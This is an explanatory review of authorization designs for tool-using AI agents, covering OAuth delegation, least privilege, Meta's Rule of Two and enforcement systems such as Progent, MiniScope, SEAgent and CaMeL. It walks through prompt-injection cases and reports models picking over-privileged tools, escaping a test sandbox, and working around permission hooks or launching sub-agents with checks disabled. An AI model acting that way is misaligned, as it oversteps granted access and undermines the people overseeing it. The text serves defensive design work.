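*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, treats the user and the organisation running the agent as separate sources of limits. A user may ask for something that the organisation forbids, and the organisation may connect a tool that a particular user has no right to use. An action should therefore go ahead only if both sets of limits allow it, and the system that decides this needs to identify both the user and the agent.

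### Naming the user, the agent and the action

OAuth is a widely used set of standards that lets a person give an application limited access to an account without sharing the password. The application receives a token and presents it with each request. Two extensions to OAuth help with agents.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, describes how a program can trade one token for another. Suppose Ben asks an agent to check an invoice against his company's order database. The agent sends two tokens to the authorization server, the service that issues tokens. The subject token identifies Ben, and the actor token identifies the agent. The server checks both, applies the company's policy and issues a new token for the database. The new token's "sub" field identifies Ben and its "act" field identifies the agent, so the database can distinguish the agent's requests from Ben's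 own.

Jones and colleagues call this delegation. In impersonation, the new token names only Ben, so the database cannot detect that an agent is involved. The standard permits both, and an agent that sends no actor token can only impersonate. A company can therefore adopt Token Exchange and still be unable to identify its agents' requests, so Emil has to check what the issued tokens contain. He should also keep them short-lived, because cancelling Ben's original token does not automatically cancel tokens the agent obtained with it. The sample tokens in the standard last between a minute and an hour.

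The second extension narrows the permission itself. Ordinary OAuth scopes are short labels such as "profile" or "email", which suit a request to read someone's profile but not a request to pay one merchant a fixed sum. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, add a field called "authorization_details" that can specify a type of resource, the actions allowed and a particular item. Their main example authorises one payment of €123.50 to one merchant's account. A token for the invoice agent that used both extensions might contain:

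```
{
  "sub": "ben@firm.example",
  "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent" },
  "exp": 1796724000,
  "authorization_details": [
    { "type": "purchase_order",
      "actions": ["read"],
      "identifier": "PO-1047" }
  ]
}
```

The holder may read purchase order 1047 for Ben, as the invoice agent, until 10:00 UTC on 8 December 2026, and may do nothing else.

Mistakes are easy to make in this format because an entry allows every action it lists on every data type it lists. If Emil wrote a single entry with the actions "read" and "write" and the data types "orders" and "recommendations", the agent could also write to orders. He needs two entries, one for reading orders and one for writing recommendations.

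Vuppala notes that neither extension defines what a user may delegate. The organisation has to decide that, and the receiving system has to enforce it. In October 2026, NIST published ten design principles for agent identity, including a distinct identity for every agent and access that is minimal, temporary and revocable. NIST acknowledged that current standards and technology do not yet fully meet all ten, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*.

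### Why a sub-agent should get less

Suppose the invoice agent creates a sub-agent to extract the text from a scanned invoice. The sub-agent needs to read one file. If it inherits all four of its parent's permissions, an instruction hidden in the scan could make it search every order or write a false recommendation. If it can read only that file, the same attack can at most corrupt the text the sub-agent returns, so the parent should still treat that text as untrusted.

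Surapani and colleagues describe authority that shrinks as it passes from the user to the organisation, the main agent, any sub-agents and finally the tools. Michael Scott, security chief at the data company Immuta, agrees in Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months*. He also worries that nobody will be able to trace a sub-agent's action back to the original request if the only evidence is a service account's name in a log.

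Token Exchange helps with tracing but does less to enforce the limits. When the parent passes work to a sub-agent, the new token can name the sub-agent as the current actor, with the parent nested inside as an earlier one. But the standard requires the receiving service to ignore earlier actors when deciding whether to allow a request, so the service cannot, for example, refuse a sub-agent because an untrusted agent created it. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) add in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that the standard has no common rules for preserving and validating such a chain over several exchanges. They have proposed some in a draft.

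Software also has no general way to check that a sub-agent's token grants less than its parent's. Permission to write may include permission to read in one system but not in another, so Lodderstedt and colleagues leave the comparison to each system's designers. Even when every sub-agent receives less than its parent, several together can do more than the user intended, as when two sub-agents each bought the one item the user wanted.

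### A GitHub token that opens forty tools

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) shows how a common credential can give an agent far more access than its task needs. In its example, a programmer connects a coding assistant to GitHub, a site that stores software projects in repositories, using an older type of personal access token with the "repo" scope. The assistant can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository the programmer can access.

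The programmer asks for a summary of the open issues in one repository, which requires two read-only tools in that repository. If the programmer has 50 repositories, as in a later part of the example, and most of the tools work in all of them, the token allows close to 2,000 combinations of tool and repository for a task that needs two.

Attackers can exploit permissions that an agent doesn't need. Parkinson and colleagues cite a reported attack in which a malicious instruction in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish their contents. A newer, fine-grained token limited to reading the public repository would have prevented this.

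However, that token would suit only the first task. Fixing a failing build, for example, requires permission to write code. Emil can list the invoice agent's operations once, but a general coding assistant needs a new list for each task, and programmers often avoid that work by issuing the broad token.

### Limits on combinations

A list of permissions can look harmless line by line and still be dangerous as a whole. The GitHub attack used three ordinary abilities: reading public issues, reading private code and publishing text. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) restricts such combinations. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of three properties within a session:

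- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change the state of something or communicate externally.

Meta's example is an email assistant that receives a spam message containing instructions to collect private messages from the inbox and send them to the attacker. The attack works only if the assistant has all three properties, so its developer can prevent it by removing any one of them. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, run in a test environment with no private data, or send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. An agent that needs all three properties requires supervision, through human approval or another reliable check.

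Read strictly, the rule applies to the invoice agent because the agent reads invoices from outsiders, sees confidential orders, and changes a queue. Ben's review provides the supervision.

An agent can satisfy the rule and still have too much access. A payment agent that reads only trusted internal records has only two of the three properties, but it could still pay the wrong supplier by mistake. Meta therefore describes the rule as a supplement to least privilege, not a substitute for it.

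### Putting a price on permissions

Parkinson and colleagues propose "elastic least privilege", a scheme for changing a general agent's permissions without asking a person about each one. The scheme is untested, and the numbers below come from a short simulation with settings they chose for illustration.

The agent starts with a small baseline of free permissions. Its owner sets an outer limit in advance, and the agent can borrow permissions within that limit by spending from a budget. The price per minute is:

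cost = s × (h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + …)

Each w is the weight of one borrowed permission: 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. Each h is a penalty for repeated requests. It starts at 1, rises when the agent has made other requests recently, and falls over time.

The multiplier s applies the Rule of Two. If φ is the share of the three risky properties that the session has already acquired, then s = 1/(1 − φ). This makes s 1.5 with one property and 3 with two. With all three, s would be infinite, and the system refuses the request however much budget remains.

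In the worked example, the baseline allows the agent to read public issues. These are untrusted input, so the multiplier is 1.5 from the start. Without any surcharge, the prices are:

| Borrowed permissions | Total weight | Multiplier | Cost per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the code of a public repository | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Read and write that code | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Read one private repository | 1 | 3 | 3 |
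| Read a private repository and write to a public one | n/a | n/a | Refused |

Write permission costs more than read permission, partly because of its weight and partly because it adds the external-action property, which doubles the price of every permission the agent has already borrowed. The agent sees these prices before it acts and can return a permission early to stop paying. Permissions expire automatically after at most 60 minutes for reading and 20 minutes for writing.

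An agent that considers the price of each permission fixes a failing build by first borrowing read access for six minutes to find the fault, then adding write access for six minutes to repair it. This costs 93 units, compared with 240 for borrowing both for 20 minutes at the outset.

The simulation also includes an attack in which a planted instruction tells the agent to collect the user's private code and publish it. The agent borrows read access to one private repository after another, but the surcharge pushes the price from 3.5 to 49.3 units a minute, and the agent cannot afford a ninth repository. When it tries to open a pull request, which would publish the code, the system refuses because the session already has the other two properties. The system refuses again after the agent loses access to the private code, because the code may still be in the model's context, the text it is working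 from.

Parkinson and colleagues are stricter here than Meta. Meta allows an agent to browse the internet and then switch to internal data, provided that it loses the ability to communicate when it switches. In the priced scheme, a session keeps every property it has ever had, so the system would deny the agent access to the internal data. That prevents some safe work, but the system doesn't have to determine whether a switch was safe.

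The budget limits total exposure even if the agent ignores the prices. In the example, it holds 600 units and refills at 5 a minute, so the agent can spend at most 900 in an hour unless its owner adds more. Access costs at least one unit a minute for each unit of weight, so the agent gets at most 900 minutes of extra read access, spread over any number of repositories. This limit holds only if every credential passes through the system that sets the prices, which is hard to ensure when tools store their own credentials. The budget also limits only the duration of access, not the harm an agent can do in that time, and copying a secret takes seconds. Parkinson and colleagues therefore recommend banning irreversible actions outright or requiring approval for each use.

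### How often agents use more access than they need

Organisations granted too much access long before they had agents. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor's analysis that found cloud accounts used only 1% of their permissions, and a study that found excess permissions in 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows. These figures don't measure whether agents use unneeded access when they have it.

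Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, using 544 simulated scenarios in eight fields, including databases, healthcare and government. Each scenario has a task and six tools, three with lower privileges and three with higher ones, and any of the six can complete the task alone. Two AI models checked that every tool was sufficient, and human reviewers then discarded unclear cases. In one scenario, the agent has to change an employee's manager. A lower-privilege tool makes the change through the personnel system, with its usual checks, while a higher-privilege tool skips those checks by writing directly to the database.

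In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the first call to each lower-privilege tool fails with a temporary error, such as a lost connection. The agent has five turns and can retry, try another tool or stop. They counted a choice as over-privileged if the agent used a higher-privilege tool before trying all the lower-privilege ones.

Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. The rates were highest for two small open models, Qwen3-8B (64.9%) and Llama-3.1-8B (55.9%). Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Tool failures made the problem worse. GPT-5.2 chose a higher-privilege tool first in only 5 scenarios, but it switched to one in 13 scenarios after one lower-privilege tool had failed and in 35 after two had failed.

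General safety training did not reliably reduce over-privileged choices. After it was trained to refuse harmful requests, Qwen2.5-7B scored far better on a test of harmful behaviour, but its rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training specifically for least privilege cut Qwen3-8B's rate to 27.0%.

A follow-up experiment shows how much these rates depend on the test's design. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, ran the same scenarios on eight models. When no tool failed, Qwen3-8B used a higher-privilege tool in only 8.1% of scenarios, so the constant errors explain most of its high rate. The official measure also misses many cases because it does not count an agent that tries each lower-privilege tool once and then switches, even though a second try would have worked.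 Kimi K2.5 scored 18.0% on the official measure but used a higher-privilege tool at some point in 87.3% of scenarios.

The follow-up also tested part of the pricing proposal by adding each tool's privilege level and a cost from 1 to 10 to its description, without enforcing anything. On Qwen3.5-397B, the official rate fell from 38.4% to 19.1%. But the model mostly still switched to higher-privilege tools after working through the lower-privilege ones, and the share of tasks it completed without a higher-privilege tool rose only from 18.8% to 21.5%. When the experimenters also told it to follow least privilege and to retry at the same level after a failure, that share reached 51.1%.

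Both experiments used simulated tools and older models, so the exact rates may not hold for current agents. In every scenario, though, the agent could use all six tools. Emil can avoid the problem more reliably by not connecting the three powerful ones.

### Narrow grants and interrupted work

Narrow permissions also have a drawback, because an agent has to stop when it lacks a permission it needs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest over-privileged rate in both experiments, but it completed only 19.9% of tasks in the follow-up. It usually tried each lower-privilege tool once, received three errors and reported the failure, often explaining that it had deliberately avoided the more powerful tools. A company might prefer that behaviour in a payment system but find it frustrating in a tool that formats reports.

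When an agent stops because it lacks a permission, someone has to decide whether to extend its access. If this happens often, people tend to approve requests without reading them or issue a broad token to stop the requests. An overly narrow initial grant can therefore leave an agent with more access than a moderate one would have.

A workable compromise is to let the agent permanently hold only the harmless permissions it uses in nearly every task, and to issue the rest for one task at a time. The records from the fifth step show when to adjust this division. Parkinson and colleagues suggest that the agent's owner should consider making a permission permanent if the agent has needed it temporarily in most recent tasks, and removing permissions the agent has stopped using. They add that frequent use shows that the agent needs a permission, but not that it is safe for the agent to hold it all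 the time. For example, an agent that releases a payment every day may still need a new permission for each one.

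## Enforcing permissions while the agent runs

The permissions Emil records for the invoice agent limit it only if a program checks every tool call against them and can block the call. That program has to be ordinary software that the model cannot change.

### Why an instruction is not a permission

Models often fail to follow written instructions, as Jing's tests showed, and the systems an agent uses don't receive those instructions. Suppose Dana writes "never release payments", but the agent's account has access to the payment system. If the model requests a payment anyway, the system accepts the account's valid credential and releases the payment. The system rejects the request only if Emil has withheld that access.

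Christodorescu and colleagues contrast language models with a hardware setting that stops a processor from running anything stored in memory reserved for data. Other defences can rely on the setting because it works every time. A check that is right 99% of the time is much weaker, since an attacker can keep trying until it fails. The researchers think it may be impossible to build provable defences on a component as unpredictable as a language model.

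Newer models do overstep less often. In November 2026, Anthropic reported tests of its Claude models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off environment that is supposed to keep a program away from everything outside it. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), there were more than 1,800 scenarios, and a model could solve most of them only by escaping. The models used credentials or files from outside the sandbox at these rates:

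| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

Even at the lowest rate, the model used something it was not supposed to reach in more than 50 scenarios. The scenarios were built to tempt the models, so the rates do not predict how often this happens in ordinary work. Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion more often than earlier models that it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour outside tests harder to predict.

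When Anthropic monitored its everyday internal use of Mythos 5.1, it found rare cases of the model working around broken permission hooks, which are small programs that check an action before it happens. In very rare cases, the model launched sub-agents with permission checks disabled. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, and the model was trying to finish the user's task. But a check that an agent can switch off gives little protection when it matters. Emil should therefore run the check under an account the agent cannot use, and make sure the agent cannot edit the rules or start a copy of itself without them.

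### The path of one tool call

Surapani and colleagues require authorisation at the tool call, because that is when a model's plan becomes an action. A policy enforcement point intercepts the call and can block it, and a policy decision point applies the rules to determine whether the call is allowed. The two components may be parts of the same program.

Suppose the invoice agent has finished reading invoice INV-3081 and wants to send Ben a recommendation.

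1. **Request.** The model produces a structured request that names a tool, `write_recommendation`, and gives its arguments. The enforcement point intercepts it before anything happens.
2. **Policy decision.** The decision point looks for a rule that lets this agent use this tool in this session. If it finds none, it refuses.
3. **Argument check.** The decision point compares the arguments with the conditions in the rule, such as which queue and which invoice the agent may write to.
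4. **Credential release.** A broker, which is a program that stores credentials on the agent's behalf, attaches the real credential to the approved request. The agent itself holds only a session token that the recommendation system would not accept.
5. **Execution.** The recommendation system checks the credential, adds the entry to Ben's queue and returns a result to the agent.
6. **Record.** The enforcement point logs the request, the decision and the result, including any refusal, for Greta to audit.

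The broker matters because an agent that held the real credential could skip the first three steps and contact the recommendation system directly. Noyan argues in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* that an agent cannot misuse a credential that is not in its context, no matter how it reasons.

A rule for this call could read:

```
allow write_recommendation when {
  queue == "ben-review" and
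  invoice == "INV-3081" and
  verdict in ["approve", "reject"]
}
```

It allows this call:

```
write_recommendation(queue="ben-review",
                     invoice="INV-3081",
                     verdict="reject")
```

It refuses this one, because the session is for a different invoice:

```
write_recommendation(queue="ben-review",
                     invoice="INV-3090",
                     verdict="approve")
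```

The software that starts the session fills in the invoice number before the model reads the invoice, so nothing in the invoice can change the rule. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for coding agents, in which software sets an upper limit on the agent's authority before the agent sees any files or tool results. A hook then checks each call before it runs. If the hook blocks a call, it returns the reason to the model, which can try something else.

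The rule cannot verify that "reject" is the right verdict, and it can miss a problem in any argument it does not check. Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, tested a coding agent that had to upload a report to an approved service. When the rule checked only the destination, the software delivered the report but could also deliver a secret from the agent's files to the same address. They concluded that authorizing a destination does not authorize the data sent there.

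Many agents lack the third step. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) reports an audit of common agent frameworks, which let a developer choose an agent's tools but do not authorise each call by default.

### Progent: rules that can widen only with approval

Writing rules by hand is practical for an invoice agent with four operations, but much harder for a general assistant whose tasks change with every request. In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes the rules and conventional software enforces them.

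Each Progent rule allows or forbids calls to a tool when their arguments meet certain conditions. Progent applies "forbid" rules first and blocks any call that no rule allows. The model writes the first set of rules from the user's request alone, before the agent has read anything untrusted.

In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. At first the agent is allowed only to search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent messages posted to Slack, so the model proposes adding tools for reading mail and posting to Slack. The agent then looks up the user's Slack name, and the model proposes limiting posts to that name. Later, one of the messages contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, which would require permission to send email.

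Progent separates these proposals with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions. If A(P) is the set of calls that the current policy allows and A(P′) is the set that the proposed policy would allow, Progent applies the proposal automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

The solver searches for a call that the new policy would allow and the old one would refuse. If it finds one, the change is an expansion and needs approval, even if the proposal also removes other permissions. For example, limiting Slack posts to one name passes automatically, but adding a tool for sending email needs approval. Even if a planted instruction fools the model that writes the rules, the model cannot widen them without approval.

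Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel, Slack and office tasks in which some material contains planted instructions. They used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. Singh and Srinivasa report from the revised evaluation that the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 79.4% to 76.3%. The share of tasks completed under attack rose from 54.0% to 61.3%, perhaps because a blocked agent receives a message to continue with the user's task. On a second test set, ASB, attack success fell from 70.3% to 3.9%.

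The software in these runs approved every expansion automatically, which Shi and colleagues chose to represent a careless user. The approval step therefore did not contribute to the low attack rate, which shows mainly that GPT-4o wrote good rules. The initial rules, without updates, cut attack success on AgentDojo to 2.5%. It fell to zero when a person reviewed the rules and every expansion, but the experimenters assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so a reviewer would have had few to consider.

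Progent assumes that the user's request is honest. It does not cover false statements in an agent's text or attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs, such as persuading an agent to choose one legitimate hotel over another. Shi and colleagues left two such attacks out of their tests.

### MiniScope: permissions fitted to a plan

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) calculates which permissions a task needs instead of letting the agent or any other model decide. The agent submits a plan listing the calls it intends to make, and MiniScope finds the smallest set of OAuth scopes that covers the plan. It asks the user to approve any scopes the agent does not already have. The user can allow a scope once, for the session or always, or refuse it. MiniScope then checks each call against the approved scopes and attaches the user's real credentials, which the agent never sees.

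The calculation is needed because services often offer several scopes for the same call. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 available methods can be authorised in more than one way. MiniScope gives each scope a cost equal to the number of methods it opens, then finds the cheapest combination that covers every call in the plan:

minimise the sum of cost(v) × x(v)

Here x(v) is 1 if MiniScope selects scope v and 0 otherwise. Suppose a plan needs two calls. One scope covers the first call and opens four methods, another covers the second and opens five, and a third covers both and opens six. Choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately gives a total of nine, while the third scope alone gives six.

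This measure counts methods and ignores the harm they can do, so a scope that allows three kinds of deletion scores lower than one that allows ten kinds of reading. Developers can substitute other scoring rules, but someone has to choose them. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that the MiniScope paper does not discuss whether its lowest-scoring set is the only one. If two sets tie, "least privilege" does not determine which one the agent should get.

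Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope with model-written requests for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom. MiniScope made tasks take 1–6% longer. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, users had to confirm 18–60% of requests, depending on how cautious they were. The experiments did not measure attack success or task completion, so they cannot show whether MiniScope is safer or more useful than Progent.

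Some real products have requested more permissions than they need. In December 2025, ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes that gave it access to 50 methods, although its listed functions needed only 32. The extra access allowed it to change and delete email, while the connector advertised only reading.

MiniScope relies on services behaving as documented and on users making sound decisions. If a planted instruction adds "delete this email" to the agent's plan and the agent doesn't yet have permission to delete, MiniScope prompts the user, who has to notice that the request is odd. If the agent already has that permission, MiniScope shows no prompt.

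### SEAgent: rules about where information has been

A rule applied to a single call cannot express "do not act on what a stranger wrote", because the call does not show what led to it. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, built SEAgent to record that history. SEAgent is a form of mandatory access control, in which the system applies central rules regardless of what the agents request.

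As the agents work, SEAgent builds a graph that links users, agents, tools and databases with an arrow for each exchange of information. Every tool carries labels for what it acts on, what it does, how sensitive the action is, and whether its output is trusted or private. Agents and databases have simpler labels. Before a tool runs, SEAgent checks the graph for forbidden paths. One rule blocks any path from an external, unfiltered source to a tool that performs a write or execute action of moderate or high sensitivity.

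The graph can also cover several agents. In a case study by Ji and colleagues, an untrusted web-browsing agent asks a trusted smart-lock agent to open the front door. The lock agent has permission to open it, so a check on its call alone would allow it. SEAgent finds a path from the untrusted agent through the trusted one to the lock and blocks the call.

No attack succeeded against SEAgent on AgentDojo, compared with 39.14% against an undefended agent. It also stopped every attack on an extended version of InjecAgent, another collection of planted instructions. For ordinary work, Ji and colleagues used a different test set, API-Bank, which scores whether an agent makes the right calls:

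| Tools needed | Undefended agent | SEAgent | Ordinary tasks that SEAgent blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 70.33% | 74.73% | 0% |
| Two | 79.27% | 71.34% | 0% |
| Three or more | 63.43% | 67.91% | 5.13% |

SEAgent's rules stopped every attack on AgentDojo, but the figures for ordinary work come from other tasks, which may have needed the forbidden paths less often. How much the rules hinder ordinary work on AgentDojo is therefore unknown.

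The invoice agent's job is to read documents from outsiders and write recommendations based on them. SEAgent's rule blocks every recommendation if Emil labels the recommendation queue as moderately sensitive, and never applies to the queue if he labels its sensitivity as low. In the two tasks that SEAgent blocked in the API-Bank tests, the agent had consulted Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues say that labelling Wikipedia as trusted would have prevented both refusals.

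SEAgent therefore depends on accurate labels, which stay fixed while it runs. Ji and colleagues had a model propose the labels and people correct them. The researchers also assume that the tools are trustworthy and that agents exceed their authority only when hostile input prompts them to. Unlike Progent, SEAgent by default allows any call that matches no rule, so a harmful call can go through if nobody wrote a rule against it.

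### CaMeL: planning without reading untrusted data

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, separates the model that plans from the data that could mislead it. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains its parts. One model, the planner, sees only the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. A second, quarantined model reads untrusted text and extracts facts from it but has no tools. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls.

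Suppose a user asks an agent to find Bob's address in a chat channel and send him the time of a meeting. The planner writes three steps: read the channel, have the quarantined model extract Bob's address, and send the message to that address. An instruction planted in the channel cannot add a step, because the planner never reads the channel, but it can still make the quarantined model return the wrong address.

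CaMeL deals with this through information-flow control, in which software restricts where data may go after an agent has read it. The interpreter labels every value with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy checks the labels on the arguments. The policy could block messages to any address that came from the channel, or require the user's approval first.

Both parts are necessary. Ji and colleagues showed that CaMeL could follow a correct plan to grant someone door access and still give it to the wrong person, because the person's identifier came from a manipulated message. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports new runs of CaMeL with its policy checks on and off. Planted instructions got through when the checks were off. Turning them on stopped every attack, but task completion fell sharply.

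How much useful work CaMeL prevents is disputed. In the original 2025 evaluation, it completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, according to Singh and Srinivasa. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, reports a much larger loss after running the released code for CaMeL and Progent through adapters on the same AgentDojo tasks:

| System | Successful attacks, of 629 | Tasks completed under attack, of 629 | Ordinary tasks completed, of 97 |
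|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | 0 | 195 | 29 |
| Progent | 20 more than SecureClaw | 337 | 59 |
| SecureClaw | Fewer than Progent | 356 | 59 |

The adapters may have handicapped CaMeL, which the developers of a competing system had no reason to tune. But the LLMbda runs also suggest a larger loss, so an organisation should not count on losing only seven percentage points. Progent also did worse than in its own paper, with at least 20 of 629 attacks succeeding, or more than 3%.

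Some of CaMeL's drawbacks come from planning in advance. If the email in Progent's example contains the list of tasks, a planner that cannot read the email cannot plan them. CaMeL also checks its policies one call at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues use the example of a security team that forbids disconnecting any computer without approval. CaMeL might run an hour of analysis before it reaches that step and detects that the plan lacks a request for approval. Their extension checks the whole plan before it starts and returns any faults to the planner for repair.

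Information-flow labels may be useful without CaMeL's two models. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes a system that uses a programming language's type checker to enforce information-flow rules. With a single ordinary agent, the system completed about as many AgentDojo tasks as CaMeL.

For the company in the example, information-flow control would matter most if an agent began to prepare payments for Carla. A rule could require every bank account number to come from Ana's supplier records. A payment using an account number taken from an invoice would then fail, even if the agent was permitted to prepare payments and had matched the invoice correctly. This would keep Ana's duty separate, which a list of permitted tools could not do.

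### What each design relies on

| Design | What it checks | Attack success | Ordinary tasks completed | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent (2025) | Each call and its arguments | AgentDojo: 39.9% to 1.0%; ASB: 70.3% to 3.9% | AgentDojo: 79.4% to 76.3% | The request is honest and approvals are sound |
| MiniScope (2025) | Each call against scopes fitted to the plan | Not measured | Not measured | Users judge requests well |
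| SEAgent (2026) | The path of information before a call | AgentDojo: 39.14% to 0% | API-Bank: between 8 points lower and 4 points higher | Labels are accurate |
| CaMeL (2025) | The source and permitted readers of each argument | AgentDojo rerun in 2026: 0% | AgentDojo: 77% in 2025, 30% in the rerun | The policies suit the task, and a planner can work without the data |

The percentages can't be used to rank the designs because the experiments used different models, attacks and tasks. An organisation can combine the designs. For example, Emil could write fixed rules for the invoice agent's four operations, use a broker for its credentials, and add an information-flow rule only where the source of a value matters.

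### Decisions that go out of date

An enforcement point can check every call and still be wrong if it relies on an old decision. In the simplest case, a program checks an agent's permissions at start-up and caches the result. If Emil withdraws the invoice agent's access at 9:20, the cached approval could let the agent keep working until its session ends at 10:00. For this reason, Surapani and colleagues recommend checking permissions at the point of use.

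Checking the permission again is not always enough, because the facts behind an approval can change too. Zhou and Zhang describe a message still waiting to be sent after its recipient's details have changed or someone has withdrawn approval. A sub-agent may also continue after its parent has abandoned the plan, or an agent may retry an action that already succeeded, which could mean making a payment twice. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) makes the same criticism of systems like Progent and MiniScope, which can permit a call even though the evidence that justified it is out of date.

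A person's decision can become outdated in the same way. MiniScope and SEAgent both offer an "always allow" option, which applies one judgement to situations the user has not seen. Emil could set these choices to expire, as he does with other permissions. For payments, the system should check the order, the approval and the supplier's account again just before sending the money.

### Policies that misread the task

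When a model writes the policy, conventional software will enforce the model's mistakes. Zhu and colleagues asked five models to choose the minimum permissions needed for plans in their ten applications. The commercial models, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, found the best answer in 70–83% of cases, and the two open models did so in only 20–34%. Errors were more common when a plan used several applications or a service had overlapping scopes. These results are from 2025, and newer models may do better.

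Some permission sets were too broad, and others left out permissions the plan needed. *Trust Is Not a Score* cites a separate study in which leading models made both mistakes, granting sensitive permissions that went unused and omitting necessary ones. Telling a model to be more cautious would not solve the problem, since it might remove the wrong permissions.

Progent's solver detects when an update expands a policy, but it has nothing to compare the first policy with. If a user asks an agent to "sort out the overdue invoices" and the model takes this to include paying them, the first policy will allow payments. Progent accepts that policy automatically unless the organisation has asked a person to review it. It is safer to set a fixed limit that no task can exceed. Progent supports this through "generic" policies, which take priority over the rules written for each task. With a generic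 policy that forbids payments, the model's reading of "sort out" would matter much less.

### Agents that use a screen

Some agents work through a screen, using a mouse pointer and keyboard. Their tool calls might be "click at 412, 630" or "press Enter". The same click could save a draft or release a payment, depending on what the screen shows, so a rule about clicks cannot distinguish the two actions. Christodorescu and colleagues call policies at this level nonsensical. Progent does not cover such agents, and CaMeL needs tools whose names and arguments have a clear meaning.

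A system called ceLLMate checks the requests a browser sends to a website. Whatever the agent clicks, the browser has to send a request before the website will release a payment, and that request can identify the action and the amount. The method needs help from the website's developers, who know what each request does. It also covers only actions that pass through the browser, so an agent that controls a whole desktop needs further checks.

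When a system offers both a screen and a programming interface, the programming interface is easier to control. If an agent has to use the screen, Emil can give it an account in which the "release payment" button does not work.

### False refusals

A guard that blocked every call would stop every attack, so a low attack rate means little without a count of the work that still gets done. *CT0* (2026) compares guards on AgentDojo tasks. One that matched fixed text patterns stopped all 64 attacks, but the agent finished only 18 of the 64 tasks under attack, compared with 42 when it had no guard. Two guards based on language models show that the cost can vary:

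| Guard | Successful attacks, of 64 | Ordinary tasks completed, of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 23 |
| First model-based guard | 4 | 13 |
| Second model-based guard | 2 | 22 |

The second guard blocked more attacks and also interfered less with ordinary work.

Singh and Srinivasa also found that strict sandboxes can block legitimate work. With no network access, no attack caused harm, but the agent completed only six of eight ordinary runs in one experiment and 12 of 24 in another, because some tasks required an upload. They then tried a rule that allowed only a report with exactly the expected text. It blocked both attacks but also rejected two harmless reports that were formatted differently. A version that ignored formatting differences accepted both harmless reports and still blocked the attacks. They ran that version only four times, so the result shows that a better rule is possible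 but not how often one will work.

Before switching on a new rule, Emil can test it on a month of past invoices and list the calls it would have refused. Some refusals will reveal permissions the agent never needed, and others will be mistakes in the rule. Fixing those mistakes first makes it less likely that someone under deadline pressure will turn off the whole check.

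## Checking what several agents can do together

Several agents can together do something nobody authorised, even if each agent passes every individual check. Ji and colleagues give an example from Android phones, where an app that can read Gmail credentials and another that has internet access can leak the credentials together, though neither could do so alone.

### A queue that controls an approval

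Suppose the invoice agent sometimes needs an old order from the company's archive. Emil is tired of approving these requests, so he sets up an access agent that can grant temporary read access to Finance records. The invoice agent writes each request and its reason to a queue, and the access agent reads the queue and decides whether to grant access.

An attacker then hides a note in an invoice, claiming that a refund is due and that Ben wants the supplier's bank details checked. The invoice agent copies these claims into a request for the bank details, which Emil had deliberately kept from it. The access agent finds the reason plausible and grants the request.

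Both agents stayed within their permissions. They even followed the rule that no agent may change its own privileges, because a different agent made the change. But the access agent's only evidence was what the invoice agent wrote, so the invoice agent in effect controlled the approval.

SEAgent can trace such a path while agents are running. Emil could also look for it beforehand, by examining the agents' permissions together.

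### Why no test works for every system

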